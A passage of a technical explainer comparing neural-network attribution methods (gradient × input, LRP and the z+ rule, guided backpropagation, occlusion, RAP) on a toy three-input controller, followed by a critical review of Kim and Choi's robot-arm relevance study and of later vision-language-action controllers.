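The joint position lowers the torque and the velocity raises it. The image feature does both, because it drives h₁ and inhibits h₂.

### Four rankings of the same inputs

Every unit is on, so each derivative is a sum over paths: 3 × (−1) = −3 for q, 5 for v, and 4 − 3 = 1 for p. Every reading is 1, so gradient × input gives the same three numbers. They sum to the torque because the controller has no biases.

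The basic LRP rule gives the same scores through a different calculation. It divides the torque's relevance of 3 into 4 for h₁, 2 for h₂ and −3 for h₃. Unit h₁ passes its 4 to p, and h₃ passes its −3 to q. The contributions to h₂ are 5 from v and −3 from p, which sum to 2, so v gets (5/2) × 2 = 5 and p gets (−3/2) × 2 = −3. The total for p is therefore 4 − 3 = 1.

Guided backpropagation sends a signal of 1 back from the torque. The signal reaches h₁ and h₂ as 1 and h₃ as −1, which the backward mask sets to zero. The scores are therefore 0 for q, 5 for v and 4 − 3 = 1 for p, and multiplying them by the readings doesn't change them. They sum to 6, the torque the controller would produce without h₃.

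The z+ rule uses only the positive contributions to the torque, which are 4 from h₁ and 2 from h₂. It assigns h₁ four sixths of the relevance, or 2, and h₂ two sixths, or 1. Unit h₃ receives none. All of h₁'s relevance goes to p. Only v contributes positively to h₂, so all of h₂'s relevance goes to v.

For occlusion, we set one input at a time to zero and run the controller again. The input's score is the original torque, 3, minus the new torque. Without q, the torque rises to 6, so the score is −3. Without v, the sum inside h₂ is −3, so h₂ outputs 0, the torque falls to 1 and the score is 2. Without p, h₁ falls from 4 to 0 but h₂ rises from 2 to 5, so the torque is 2 and the score is 1.

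| Method | q | v | p | Sum | Order by size | Image share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input; basic LRP | −3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | v, q, p | 11% |
| GBP × input | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 | v, p, q | 17% |
| z+ rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | p, v, q | 67% |
| Occlusion | −3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | q, v, p | 17% |

The image share is p's part of the total after taking absolute values. It ranges from 11% to 67% for one torque from one controller, and no two rows have the same order.

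### Masked weights and masked gradients

Both filtered methods give q a score of zero because h₃ feeds the torque through a weight of −1. The z+ rule drops h₃ for its negative contribution, and guided backpropagation drops it for its negative gradient. Yet removing q would double the torque, a larger change than removing either of the other inputs would cause. An engineer who read only these two rows of the table might wrongly conclude that the controller doesn't need the joint encoder. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) warns that guided backpropagation can miss inputs that contribute negatively, and a later review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), calls the method unsuitable for finding them.

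The two filters treat the connection from p to h₂, which has a weight of −3, differently. The z+ rule ignores this connection, so inhibiting h₂ does not reduce the relevance p received through h₁. Guided backpropagation tests the signal arriving at h₂, which is +1, and then passes it back through every weight, including the −3. Kim and Choi cite this difference between masking weights and masking gradients when explaining why their methods' results differ slightly.

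The effect can be large. Suppose the inhibiting weight were −4 instead of −3, so that h₂ = 1 and τ = 2. A rise in p now adds to h₁ exactly what it takes from h₂, so the torque stays at 2 for any p between 0 and 1. Gradient × input, guided backpropagation and occlusion all give p a score of zero. The z+ rule divides the torque in the ratio 4 to 1, giving 1.6 to p and 0.4 to v. The image feature p therefore gets 80% of the relevance, although changing it within that range would not change the torque. Without inhibition, its share would be 44%. Under the z+ rule, the more strongly p suppresses h₂, the larger p's share of the relevance.

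Masking the negative terms puts p ahead of v in the original controller only if the method also normalises. If we drop the negative terms without normalising, p gets 4 and v gets 5. If we normalise but keep the negative terms, we have the basic LRP rule, and v is still ahead. Normalising limits v's score to the relevance of h₂, which depends on the unit's output of 2 after inhibition, not on the 5 that v put in. The z+ rule then halves every amount, because positive contributions totalling 6 share a torque of 3. So v's score falls from 5 to 2 and then to 1, while p's falls only from 4 to 2.

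Guided backpropagation's scores also depend on which ReLU units it filters. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried two forms of the modified backward pass, one for every ReLU in the network and one for only those in the image-filter layers. Every input to an image classifier passes through the image filters, but in a controller such as the PR2's, the configuration input joins after them. The restricted form would therefore filter the image's scores and leave the joint readings with their ordinary gradients. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the later layers of such a controller, q would score −3 in the restricted form and 0 in the full one.

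Relative attributing propagation also gives q a score, but calculates it differently. It takes the contributions 4, 2 and −3, drops their signs and rescales them to sum to the torque, which gives the hidden units 4/3, 2/3 and 1. The controller has no deeper hidden layers, so the only remaining step is to apply the zB rule at the sensors. If each reading can range from −1 to 1, p is already at the limit that lowers h₂ most, so it receives no relevance from that unit. The scores are about 1.33 for p, 1 for q and 0.67 for v. This is a fifth ranking of the inputs, and q's score is positive although q opposed the torque.

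### The threshold that occlusion crosses

Occlusion gives q and p the same scores as gradient × input, but it gives v a score of 2 instead of 5 because h₂ has a threshold. As v falls from 1, the torque falls five times as fast until v reaches 0.6. At that point 5v equals 3p, h₂ switches off, and lowering v further has no effect.

Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion with a zero baseline equals the input multiplied by the output's average derivative between zero and the input's current value. For v, the derivative is 0 over the lower 60% of that range and 5 over the upper 40%, so the average is 2. For q and p, the derivative of the torque is constant over the whole range, so the average equals the current derivative and the two methods agree.

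The occlusion scores sum to 0, though setting all three inputs to zero would lower the torque by 3 newton-metres, because removing inputs one at a time misses how v and p interact. Removing v lowers the torque by 2 newton-metres when p is present, but by 5 when p is already gone, since nothing then inhibits h₂. The Shapley value averages these two cases and gives v a score of 3.5. Removing p lowers the torque by 1 with v present and by 4 without it, so p scores 2.5, and q stays at −3. These scores sum to 3 and have the same order as gradient × input. The matching order is a point in favour of gradient × input on this controller, if the engineer accepts the Shapley value's definition of contribution and its zero baseline.

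### Reversing the motor's sign

Which direction of rotation counts as positive is a convention, and two manufacturers may choose differently. Reversing it changes the last line of the controller to

τ = −h₁ − h₂ + h₃ = −3.

The arm moves exactly as before. The gradient × input scores only change sign, to 3 for q, −5 for v and −1 for p, and so do the occlusion scores. Each method's ranking of the inputs by absolute value stays the same.

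The rankings from the filtered methods reverse. In guided backpropagation, the signals reaching h₁ and h₂ are now −1 and the signal reaching h₃ is +1, so the method keeps only h₃, the one unit it blocked before. Multiplied by the inputs, its scores are 3 for q and zero for v and p. Under the plain z+ rule, only h₃ makes a positive contribution, and q receives the entire −3. Both methods therefore attribute the output entirely to the joint position under this convention and not at all under the other.

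| Method | Original sign (q, v, p) | Reversed sign (q, v, p) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input; basic LRP | −3, 5, 1 | 3, −5, −1 |
| GBP × input | 0, 5, 1 | 3, 0, 0 |
| z+ rule, as it stands | 0, 1, 2 | −3, 0, 0 |
| Occlusion | −3, 2, 1 | 3, −2, −1 |

Explaining −τ whenever the torque is negative makes the result independent of the sign convention, and Kim and Choi use a fix of this kind. The filtered methods then always show the inputs that contributed to the final torque and omit those that opposed it.

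Even with this repair, the scores jump whenever a torque passes through zero, as it often does when an arm speeds up and then brakes. If q increases while v and p stay at 1, then τ = 6 − 3q in the original convention. At q = 1.9 the torque is 0.3, and the z+ rule gives 0.2 to p, 0.1 to v and nothing to q. At q = 2.1 the torque is −0.3, so we explain −τ, and q receives all of the relevance. The joint position's share goes from 0% to 100% over a small movement, although the weights, derivatives and units' on-off states stay the same. By gradient × input, with absolute values, q's share rises only from 49% to 51%. A sudden change in a plot of filtered relevance over time could therefore mean that the controller has started to use a different sensor, or only that a motor's torque has changed direction.

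Running guided backpropagation from τ and then from −τ recovers what a single run leaves out. The first run gives v a score of 5 and p a score of 1, and the second gives q a score of 3. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives −3 for q, 5 for v and 1 for p, the same scores as gradient × input. The match is exact because the controller has one hidden layer, so each active unit with a non-zero gradient passes its signal in exactly one run. In a deeper network, each run would filter its signals again at every layer, and the difference would generally not equal the gradient.

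### Reversing a sensor's sign

We can also reverse a sensor's positive direction. Suppose the velocity sensor now reads −1 for the same motion, and we change its weight from 5 to −5 to compensate. The product is still 5, h₂ is still 2 and the torque is still 3.

The derivative with respect to v becomes −5, and multiplying it by the reading of −1 gives 5, so gradient × input does not change. Guided backpropagation has no mask at the sensors, so it also gives v a score of 5 after the multiplication. Without the multiplication, its score for v would have changed from 5 to −5.

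The result of the z+ rule depends on whether it masks negative weights or negative products. If it masks negative weights, both connections into h₂ disappear, because their weights are −5 and −3. The unit then has a relevance of 1 but no input to pass it to, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Software that adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid this would lose the relevance without warning. The scores would be 2 for p and 0 for v and q, a total of 2 for a torque of 3. If the rule masks negative products instead, (−1) × (−5) = 5 remains, v again receives a relevance of 1, and the scores match the original answer.

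Weight masking can also fail less visibly. If a unit has inputs of −1 and 1 and weights of 2 and 5, weight masking removes neither weight because both are positive, and the contributions are −2 and 5. The shares are then −2/3 and 5/3, although the z+ rule is supposed to produce shares between 0 and 1. Product masking gives shares of 0 and 1.

Both versions appear in the literature under the same name. Montavon and colleagues mask weights, which is harmless for the non-negative inputs they assume, while Sixt and colleagues mask products. Software libraries have also differed. In January 2024, a user of Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, reported that its version of the rule removed negative weights, whereas the published formula removes negative products. Zennit, another library, accepts negative inputs in its version, unlike the original rule, according to its documentation. Julia-XAI's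 *LRP Rule Overview* gives the formula with masked products. An engineer can check which version a library uses by running this controller through it twice, with v set to 1 and then to −1. If v's score changes, the library masks weights.

### Moving a sensor's zero

A joint encoder, the sensor that measures a joint's angle, has a zero point that a technician can set anywhere. Suppose moving it changes the reading to r = q + m for some constant m. Changing h₃ to ReLU(3r − 3m) compensates exactly, so the torque is unchanged in every posture.

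Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested attribution methods with this kind of shift. They argue that a method should satisfy "input invariance": if a transformation of the input makes no difference to the model, it should make no difference to the explanation. They trained a network with three hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits from pixels between 0 and 1. They then built a second network for pixels between −1 and 0 by adjusting only the first layer's biases. The two networks made identical predictions, with an accuracy of 98.3%. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical heatmaps for both, because neither multiplies by the pixel values. The heatmaps from gradient × input changed, as did those from LRP, which the paper treats as deep Taylor decomposition with a root point of zero. (This is the basic LRP rule and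 not the z+ rule.)

The table below uses the controller to show how large the effect can be. Only the encoder's zero point changes, while the joint stays in the same physical position and the torque stays at 3.

| Encoder reading | Bias of h₃ | Gradient for q | Gradient × input for q | Part due to the bias | Occlusion for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 | −3 | 3 | −6 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
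| 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | −6 | 3 | −3 |

Gradient × input can rank the joint position first (at a reading of 2), second or last in importance. At a reading of −1, the joint position appears to support the torque that it opposes. The basic LRP rule gives the same scores and assigns the difference to the bias. The occlusion score also changes, because a reading of zero now means a different posture. The score is −3 in both of the last two rows because the replacement value reduces h₃ to zero in each.

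The first row also shows that someone can choose the score in advance. To give q a score of 3, they would divide 3 by the gradient, −3, and shift the encoder so that it reads −1. Kindermans and colleagues used this calculation to make a digit classifier's heatmap show a hand-drawn cat. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible, and the cat still appeared. They add that a person would notice a cat in a heatmap but might miss the same manipulation when the inputs are hard to inspect by eye. Joint angles in a list are surely hard to inspect this way.

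The filtered methods seem safe in this example only because they give q a score of zero to begin with. With the motor's sign reversed, guided backpropagation multiplied by the input gives q a score of 3r, which is −3, 0, 3 and 6 for the four readings. The z+ rule's scores change if we shift the image feature so that its present value reads 0. Unit h₁ then needs a bias of 4 to keep its output. The bias takes all of the unit's relevance, which is 2, so p drops from first place to a score of zero.

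The underlying problem is the reference value. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes that the basic LRP rule in effect uses zero as its root point, although zero is not generally a valid root. Zero is valid in the original controller because all-zero inputs produce no torque, but once the encoder reads 0 in the present posture, they produce h₃ = 3 and a torque of −3.

Normalising the readings by subtracting their training average would cancel the encoder's offset, but the score would then depend on the training data. If the average position in the original units was 0.5, q would score −3 × (1 − 0.5) = −1.5. Kindermans and colleagues say that normalisation protects many of the methods against this shift but is not a general solution. PatternAttribution, which derives its root point from how inputs and outputs vary together in the data, was the only attribution method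 that passed all their tests.

Another option is to fix the reference as a physical posture instead of a number. The score −3 × (r − r₀), where r₀ is the encoder's reading in the chosen posture, does not change when the zero moves, because r and r₀ move together. The zB rule has the same advantage if its limits are the joint's mechanical stops. However, each joint needs its own reference, because encoders on different joints can have different offsets. Kindermans and colleagues found the same problem with pixels when they tested integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient between a baseline and the input and multiplies it by the difference. With the data's lowest pixel value as the baseline for every pixel, the method handled a shift that was equal for all pixels but failed when the shift formed a checkered pattern.

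The engineer still has to choose the posture, and any joint angle that matches it scores zero.

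## The robot-arm study that compared three methods

Kim and Choi applied deep Taylor decomposition, relative attributing propagation and guided backpropagation to the same robot controllers and compared the resulting relevance shares. They presented the work at the International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS), which was officially in Prague but took place online from 27 September to 1 October 2021. The date 2023 refers to a copy that appeared on the web later. The conference paper is only seven pages long and omits some details that affect its numbers.

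Kim and Choi ran deep Taylor decomposition with the z+ rule and multiplied the GBP scores by the inputs. Choi also helped Nam and colleagues develop RAP.

### Controllers trained by guided policy search

Kim and Choi took the network design and the training method, guided policy search, from Levine and colleagues. Guided policy search begins with a separate, simple controller for each training condition, such as each target position. At every time step, the controller computes the torques as a linear function of the robot's state and adds random variation. It has to work only in its own condition, and it can use information that the final network won't have, such as the target's exact position. The network then learns to reproduce the torques of all the simple controllers from images and configuration readings. The two stages alternate, with a penalty for differences between the network and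 the simple controllers, until they behave alike.

Kim and Choi trained one network for each of four tasks, three in the physics simulator MuJoCo and one on a real robot:

- **Reaching.** A simulated arm with two joints moves its hand to one of four targets. The configuration input contains the positions and velocities of the joints and of the hand.
- **Peg insertion.** A simulated arm with seven joints starts from one of four positions and puts a peg into a hole. The configuration input contains joint positions and joint velocities.
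- **Door opening.** A simulated seven-joint arm with a hook on its hand opens a door, again from four starting positions.
- **Baxter reaching.** Baxter, a two-armed research robot, brings a block in its right hand to its left hand. The network receives the joint positions and velocities of the right arm only, so it has to find the left hand in the image.

The image filters end in a layer called the spatial softmax, which complicates the attribution. For each of 32 filters, the layer turns the responses across the picture into weights that sum to 1,

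s = eᵃ / Σ eᵃ,

where a is the filter's response at one position and the sum runs over all positions. It then uses these weights to average the coordinates of the positions, which gives one feature point per filter. The gradient can pass back through the exponentials without difficulty, but the z+ rule and RAP apply to ordinary weighted sums. Kim and Choi do not state how they carried relevance through this layer. Nor do they say whether they added up the image's relevance at the feature points or at the pixels. For GBP these two totals can differ, because the method doesn't conserve relevance.

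### One ranking from several torques

A seven-joint arm has seven torques, and each one has its own ranking of the sensors. Kim and Choi merge the rankings by weighting each torque according to its effect on the hand. If Rᵢ(τⱼ) is the relevance of sensor i for torque τⱼ, the merged score is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ αⱼ · Rᵢ(τⱼ), with αⱼ proportional to Δpⱼ / τⱼ.

Here Δpⱼ is how far the hand would move in one time step if joint j alone applied its torque. They calculate it from a model of the arm's dynamics and geometry. Where no such model exists, they set every αⱼ to 1.

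Suppose a shoulder torque of 4 newton-metres would move the hand 8 mm by itself, and a wrist torque of 1 newton-metre would move it 0.5 mm. The weights are 2 and 0.5. If the method conserves relevance, the shoulder's scores sum to 4 and the wrist's to 1, so after weighting they sum to 8 and 0.5, and each joint counts in proportion to how far it moves the hand. With GBP the scores don't sum to the torque, so the joints count differently. Two methods could therefore report different shares for the camera even if they divided each torque in the same proportions.

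The distance also misses some of the hand's motion. Kim and Choi's description suggests that they measure how far a single point moves. If so, a torque that twists the wrist about its own axis gets a weight near zero, even if the twist lines up the peg with the hole. Levine and colleagues describe the hand's position by three points on it. Measuring how far all three move would also count rotation.

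### Flipping signs for negative outputs and inputs

Negative torques cause two problems for the z+ rule. Its derivation may have no root point for a negative output, and positive relevance from one torque can cancel negative relevance from another when they meet in the last hidden layer. Kim and Choi call the cancellation "relevance degradation". They fix both problems by explaining the absolute value of a negative torque, which amounts to reversing the signs of the weights that feed it. In the notation used so far, their **Equation 1** is

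Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( [Zⱼ > 0] · aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ⁺ − [Zⱼ < 0] · aᵢwᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ⁻ ) · Rⱼ,

where Zⱼ = Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ, i is a unit in the last hidden layer and j is a torque. For a positive torque, only the first fraction remains, and this is the ordinary z+ rule. For a negative torque, only the second remains. In the earlier example, where two units contributed +1 and −4 to a torque of −3, the second unit now receives −(−4/−4) × (−3) = 3 and the first receives nothing. The relevance goes to the unit that produced the motion, and it is positive.

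The equation can select the wrong fraction because Zⱼ leaves out the bias. If the contributions sum to 1 and the bias is −2, the torque is −1, but Zⱼ is positive, so the equation uses the first fraction. The units that opposed the torque then receive all of its relevance, with a negative sign, which is the fault the equation was meant to remove. Testing the sign of the torque instead of Zⱼ would avoid this.

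Joint angles and velocities can also be negative, so Kim and Choi reverse the sign of each negative reading together with the signs of its weights. The unit above receives the same sum as before. Their **Equation 2**, with one correction, is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( [xᵢ > 0] · xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ + [xᵢ < 0] · xᵢwᵢⱼ⁻ ) / Σₕ ( [xₕ > 0] · xₕwₕⱼ⁺ + [xₕ < 0] · xₕwₕⱼ⁻ ) · Rⱼ.

The printed version omits the final Rⱼ. Without it, the fractions for each unit j sum to 1 whatever the unit's relevance, so the total over all sensors would equal the number of units in the layer, regardless of the torque. The omission is almost certainly a misprint, because the surrounding text describes relevance passing to the inputs.

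Equation 2 keeps positive products and drops negative ones. It is the version of the z+ rule that gave the same answer when we reversed the velocity sensor of the three-input controller.

The w² rule is an alternative to Equation 2 for handling negative inputs. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it in the first layer of every network when applying LRP to video-game agents and to a biomechanical model whose inputs can be negative. Unlike Equation 2, the w² rule can give relevance to a joint velocity of zero.

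### How much relevance went to the camera

Averaged over a whole movement, the image and configuration inputs received approximately these shares:

| Task | Image | Configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, simulated | 20% | 80% |
| Peg insertion, simulated | 60% | 40% |
| Door opening, simulated | 30% | 70% |
| Reaching, Baxter | 35% | 65% |

In the simulated reaching task, the image, joint positions and hand position together received over 90% of the relevance, and the velocities received the rest. Kim and Choi report that all three methods ranked joint position first, the image second and velocity last for both door opening and the Baxter robot.

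They conclude that position is the most valuable input in all the tasks, but their own figures contradict this for peg insertion. In that task, the image has a 60% share and the whole configuration input has 40%, so joint position, which is part of the configuration input, can't have more than 40%.

Comparing the tasks with one another is also risky. The simulated reaching network receives the hand's position and velocity as well as the joints', although the joint angles determine the hand's position. Its 80% is spread over more inputs than Baxter's 65%, and some of those inputs repeat the same information. The extra inputs may explain the difference between the two reaching tasks as much as the change from simulation to a real robot does.

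### The shares over the course of a movement

In all four tasks, the image's share started high and then fell considerably. Joint position's share started low and rose steeply, while velocity's share fell. Kim and Choi found this pattern surprising because they had trained each network separately.

They attribute this to the training conditions. At the start, the joint angles are similar in all four conditions and do not indicate where the target is, so the network has to use the image. Later, the four trajectories have separated, so the joint angles show which one the arm is on, and the network needs little else to follow it. They say guided policy search encourages this reliance on joint angles because the network learns to follow the average path of each simple controller, and the random variation around that path shrinks as the arm approaches the target.

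The explanation is plausible. If it is right, the network chooses among four memorised paths and then follows one by its joint angles. That would make it fragile in much the same way as the pen-holder controller that failed when the table height changed.

Experiments on newer controllers support part of the pattern. In Kim and Park's phase-by-phase tests, the wrist camera was prominent early in one group of ten tasks, and the body readings became more important later. In another group, importance shifted from the wrist camera to a camera that views the scene from outside. So the shift from vision to joint readings happens in some tasks but not in all.

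*When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a high image share means good use of the image. Lu and colleagues ran a camera-only controller on a simulated assembly task, but for ten time steps they replaced its actions with those of a second controller that also received body readings. The replacement made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but it clearly reduced performance when the arm had to change its motion and locate a part. They conclude that the second controller makes little use of vision at these moments. In their account, the body readings are simpler and reduce the training error faster, so the image layers learn less.

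The swap exchanges whole controllers, so it can't prove that vision is at fault. These networks also learned from demonstrations, whereas Kim and Choi's learned by guided policy search. But repeating the swap on Kim and Choi's networks, at the start of the movement and again near the target, would show whether a high initial camera share goes with good visual control.

#### Does velocity matter less near the target?

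Kim and Choi infer from the falling curve that velocity is responsible for "global manipulation", the large movement towards the target, and position for the fine work close to it. A simpler possibility is that the curve falls because an arm usually slows down as it reaches its target, and gradient × input multiplies the controller's sensitivity to velocity by the velocity itself. This explanation follows from the formulas, but nobody has tested it on these networks.

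Suppose a torque changes by 2 newton-metres for each radian per second of elbow velocity throughout the movement. The score is 3 at 1.5 radians per second and 0.2 at 0.1 radians per second, a fall of 93%, although the controller is equally sensitive to velocity at both speeds. Scores from the z+ rule with Equation 2 and from GBP multiplied by the input depend on the reading in the same way.

A direct test would be to add the same small amount, say 0.1 radians per second, to the velocity reading at every time step and record how much the torques change. If they change as much near the target as at the start, the falling share reflects only the falling speed. A second check would be to recompute the curves with the w² rule at the sensors, since that rule doesn't use the readings.

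RAP might already provide some evidence, because its original form ends with the zB rule, which can give a stationary joint a sizeable share. If Kim and Choi kept that rule and RAP's velocity curve still fell, speed alone would be a poor explanation. They do not say whether they kept it or used Equation 2 instead.

The rising curve for joint position has a related weakness. Kim and Choi describe the joint readings as centred on zero, and the score grows with distance from zero. If the arm starts near zero and moves away, position's relevance rises because of the movement alone. The shift test of Kindermans and colleagues would reveal this effect. If zero were set at the final posture, the position readings would approach zero at the target, and their scores might well fall where they now rise.

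### Moving the target during a run

Kim and Choi also moved the target to a random point between the positions used in training while the arm was moving toward it. They tracked the shares using only the z+ rule, which they preferred for its theoretical basis. The position share dropped suddenly and recovered several time steps later. The image and velocity shares rose immediately after the change, and the velocity share then fell again.

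This is the only experiment in the study that deliberately changes an input, and it supports the view that the scores track something real. The joint readings are still the same at the moment of the change, so any immediate change in the shares, including the velocity share, must come through the image. An immediate rise in the velocity share can't be due to speed because the arm has had no time to speed up, although a slower rise could be.

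It is less clear that the controller now relies on vision instead of position. The new target may require some joints to push the other way, and the relevance assigned by a filtered method can jump from one sensor to another when a torque passes through zero, as it did in the three-input controller. Shares also sum to 100%, so position's share would fall if the other inputs gained relevance, even if its own relevance stayed the same. Plotting the unnormalised scores with the signs of the torques would help separate these cases. Kim and Choi do not report whether the arm reached the new target, which would show whether the extra relevance on the image led to a useful correction.

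### High relevance on the wrong part of the picture

Kim and Choi made the heatmaps with deep Taylor decomposition, and some of the results were surprising. In the simulated reaching task, most feature points lay on the target, but two others, at the top middle and bottom right of the image, had high relevance even though they seemed irrelevant. For peg insertion, the points on the robot arm scored higher than almost all others, but a point on top of the desk also scored high. For door opening, the points that seemed irrelevant scored highest. Baxter's network responded to the block and the arm, but more strongly to features at the top right and the bottom of the image.

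All the networks nevertheless completed their tasks. Kim and Choi conclude that networks can succeed without using task-relevant image features, and that they rely more on irrelevant features as tasks become more complex. The evidence for the second conclusion is only suggestive, because it comes from four networks and depends on human judgement of which features are relevant.

Another possible explanation for the desk point is that the spatial softmax always produces 32 feature points, even if fewer would do. With a fixed camera, a point that settles on a mark on the desk has nearly the same coordinates in every picture, so it adds a constant to the units above it, much as a bias does. The z+ rule gives the point relevance for that constant, even though the point never makes the torques differ between runs. If this is right, the heatmap correctly shows where part of the torque comes from,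 and the network's success is no surprise. Recording how much each point moves between runs would test this inference. Covering the mark would instead test whether the network breaks when the constant changes.

Agrawal and colleagues found a similar effect in a much newer controller. Their heatmaps highlighted corners of the image that had nothing to do with the task. They attribute this to the controller's vision transformer, a type of image network known to store information about the whole picture in patches that have little content of their own. If they are right, the corner patches matter to the controller because of this stored information, not because of anything visible there. Their explanation can't apply directly to Kim and Choi's networks, which have no transformer. But in both cases, the heatmap may highlight a different part of the image from the one that held the useful information.

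### How well the three methods agreed

Kim and Choi report that the methods mostly agreed. The average shares showed "a consistent tendency" across methods for each task, and the curves over time rose and fell together. In peg insertion, for example, the configuration share increased at time step 1 under all three methods. They call the differences slight and attribute them to the masking of weights in the z+ rule and of gradients in GBP.

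The study did not test that cause. Testing it would require a version of each method with only one component changed, such as the z+ rule without its normalisation. In the three-input controller, masking put the image feature ahead of the velocity only when combined with normalisation, so masking is unlikely to be the full explanation.

Kim and Choi also publish little evidence that the methods agree. They show the results of all three side by side only for door opening. For the other tasks, they print only the charts from deep Taylor decomposition, citing lack of space. They don't calculate a rank correlation or any other measure of agreement. The error bars show how the shares vary within a movement, so they don't indicate how much the shares would change if someone retrained the network.

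#### Which version of guided backpropagation?

The original rule of Springenberg and colleagues tests the sum of the signals that reach a ReLU unit. The formula that Kim and Choi print is different:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢ > 0] · [∂Rⱼ/∂xᵢ > 0] · ∂Rⱼ/∂xᵢ.

The printed formula tests for a negative gradient inside the sum, so the test applies to each connection separately. In the three-input controller, the image feature p sends a positive signal of 4 through one unit and a negative signal of −3 through another. The original rule adds them and gives p a score of 1, while the printed formula drops the −3 and gives p a score of 4. Velocity scores 5 under both, so the image share rises from 17% to 44%, compared with 67% under the z+ rule. Removing negative connections individually brings GBP closer to the z+ rule, which could explain some of the reported agreement.

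If the printed formula applies to the sensors as well as to the hidden units, its condition xᵢ > 0 also has the odd effect of giving every negative joint angle or velocity a score of zero. Kim and Choi's sentence about zeroing negative gradients fits the original rule better, and their software may have followed that rule, but the paper doesn't settle this.

The paper also doesn't specify whether GBP received the sign repair. Kim and Choi present the repair as a change to relevance propagation, and Equations 1 and 2 are relevance propagation rules. Without the repair, GBP would assign all the attribution to the joint position in the reversed three-input controller, while the repaired z+ rule assigns it none. This disagreement should be visible for an arm whose torques are often negative. The similar charts for door opening therefore suggest that GBP had some form of repair, though averaging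 over many time steps and seven joints could also hide the disagreement.

RAP and GBP multiplied by the input can both give negative scores, but Kim and Choi do not state whether they computed the shares from signed scores or absolute values.

### Robot controllers since 2021

Kim and Choi's network had separate inputs for the image and the joint readings, a ReLU after every hidden layer, and one set of torques as its output. Many current controllers are vision-language-action models, which share few of these features. The Evo-1 model that Agrawal and colleagues study predicts 50 future actions at once. It starts from random numbers and refines them into actions over 32 steps, and the robot carries out about the first 15 actions before the model receives a new observation. Anyone applying an attribution method must therefore choose which of these steps and actions to explain. Agrawal and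 colleagues add up the squared outputs of all 32 steps.

These models also rely on attention layers, which compute new weights for every input, whereas the z+ rule assumes fixed weights. Agrawal and colleagues mention an extension of LRP with conservation rules for attention, but point out that such methods assume a single pass through the network, without repeated refinement. Their own method normalises the scores for image patches and instruction words separately and treats the body readings on a third path. It shows which patches or joints matter most within each group, but does not produce a ratio like the 30:70 that Kim and Choi report for door opening.

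The body readings no longer have a standard place in the network either. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, compared five ways of feeding them to the same model. One rounds each reading to one of 256 levels and writes the result into the text instruction, which adds about 66 text tokens. Rounding has no useful derivative, so gradient × input and GBP can score only the tokens that represent the reading, not the sensor itself. Another places the readings next to the image and the instruction, where they affect how the model processes the image. When Zhao and colleagues switched the readings off, the attention from the instruction's words to the image patches shifted by 17.3% on average. Part of the readings' effect then reaches the actions through the image, so the division of credit between the two depends even more on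 how credit is defined.

On 45 short kitchen tasks in simulation, the model succeeded 54.6% of the time without body readings and 57.7% with the best of the five designs. This gain is small compared with the 65% to 80% shares that the configuration input received in three of Kim and Choi's four tasks, but the two results measure different things. Zhao and colleagues trained a new model for each design, so a model without joint readings can learn to locate the arm from its camera images. Kim and Choi calculated their shares for networks that had already learned to rely on the readings.

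Zhao and colleagues also report a result relevant to velocity's low ranking. The body readings in their main experiments contain positions and orientations but no velocities. On 20 longer tasks, success rose from 28.2% to 39.0% when the part of the model that generates actions received the last eight readings instead of one. Filling the eight places with copies of the current reading gave only 30.8%, so most of the gain came from how the readings changed over time. The history may help by showing which stage of the task the robot has reached, but the arm's velocity, the input that Kim and Choi ranked last, can also be worked out from it.

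## What mathematics says about the rules

Kim and Choi found that their three methods largely agreed, but the agreement alone is not enough to tell how much of it came from the controllers. Part of that question can be answered with algebra. Some attribution methods give identical scores on every ReLU network, and others tend towards the same scores even when the weights are random.

### Relevance propagation as a modified gradient

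Researchers often sort attribution methods into gradient-based and relevance-based groups. Ancona and colleagues proved that the epsilon rule of LRP belongs to both. They assume that each unit computes a weighted sum followed by an activation function f, that zⱼ includes the bias, and that ε is small enough to ignore.

Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the returning signal by the derivative f′(zⱼ) at each unit. Suppose we multiply by the ratio of the unit's output to its input, f(zⱼ)/zⱼ, instead. Let mⱼ be the modified derivative of the torque that results. The proof shows that Rⱼ = aⱼmⱼ for every unit, working back from the torque:

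1. At the torque, the relevance is τ, the output is τ and the modified derivative is 1, so the equation holds.

2. Suppose it holds for every unit j in some layer. The LRP rule then gives a unit i in the layer below

   Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼmⱼ.

3. Since aⱼ = f(zⱼ), we can rearrange this as

   Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (f(zⱼ)/zⱼ) · mⱼ.

   The sum is one step of the modified backpropagation, so it equals mᵢ, and Rᵢ = aᵢmᵢ.

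Repeating the last two steps down to the sensors gives Rᵢ = xᵢmᵢ. For a ReLU unit, the ratio is 1 when zⱼ is positive and 0 when it is negative, the same as its derivative. So the modified derivative is the ordinary gradient, and LRP is gradient × input.

The proof makes no assumption about training and allows biases, so the two methods still match each other in networks with biases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states the equivalence only for ReLU networks without biases.

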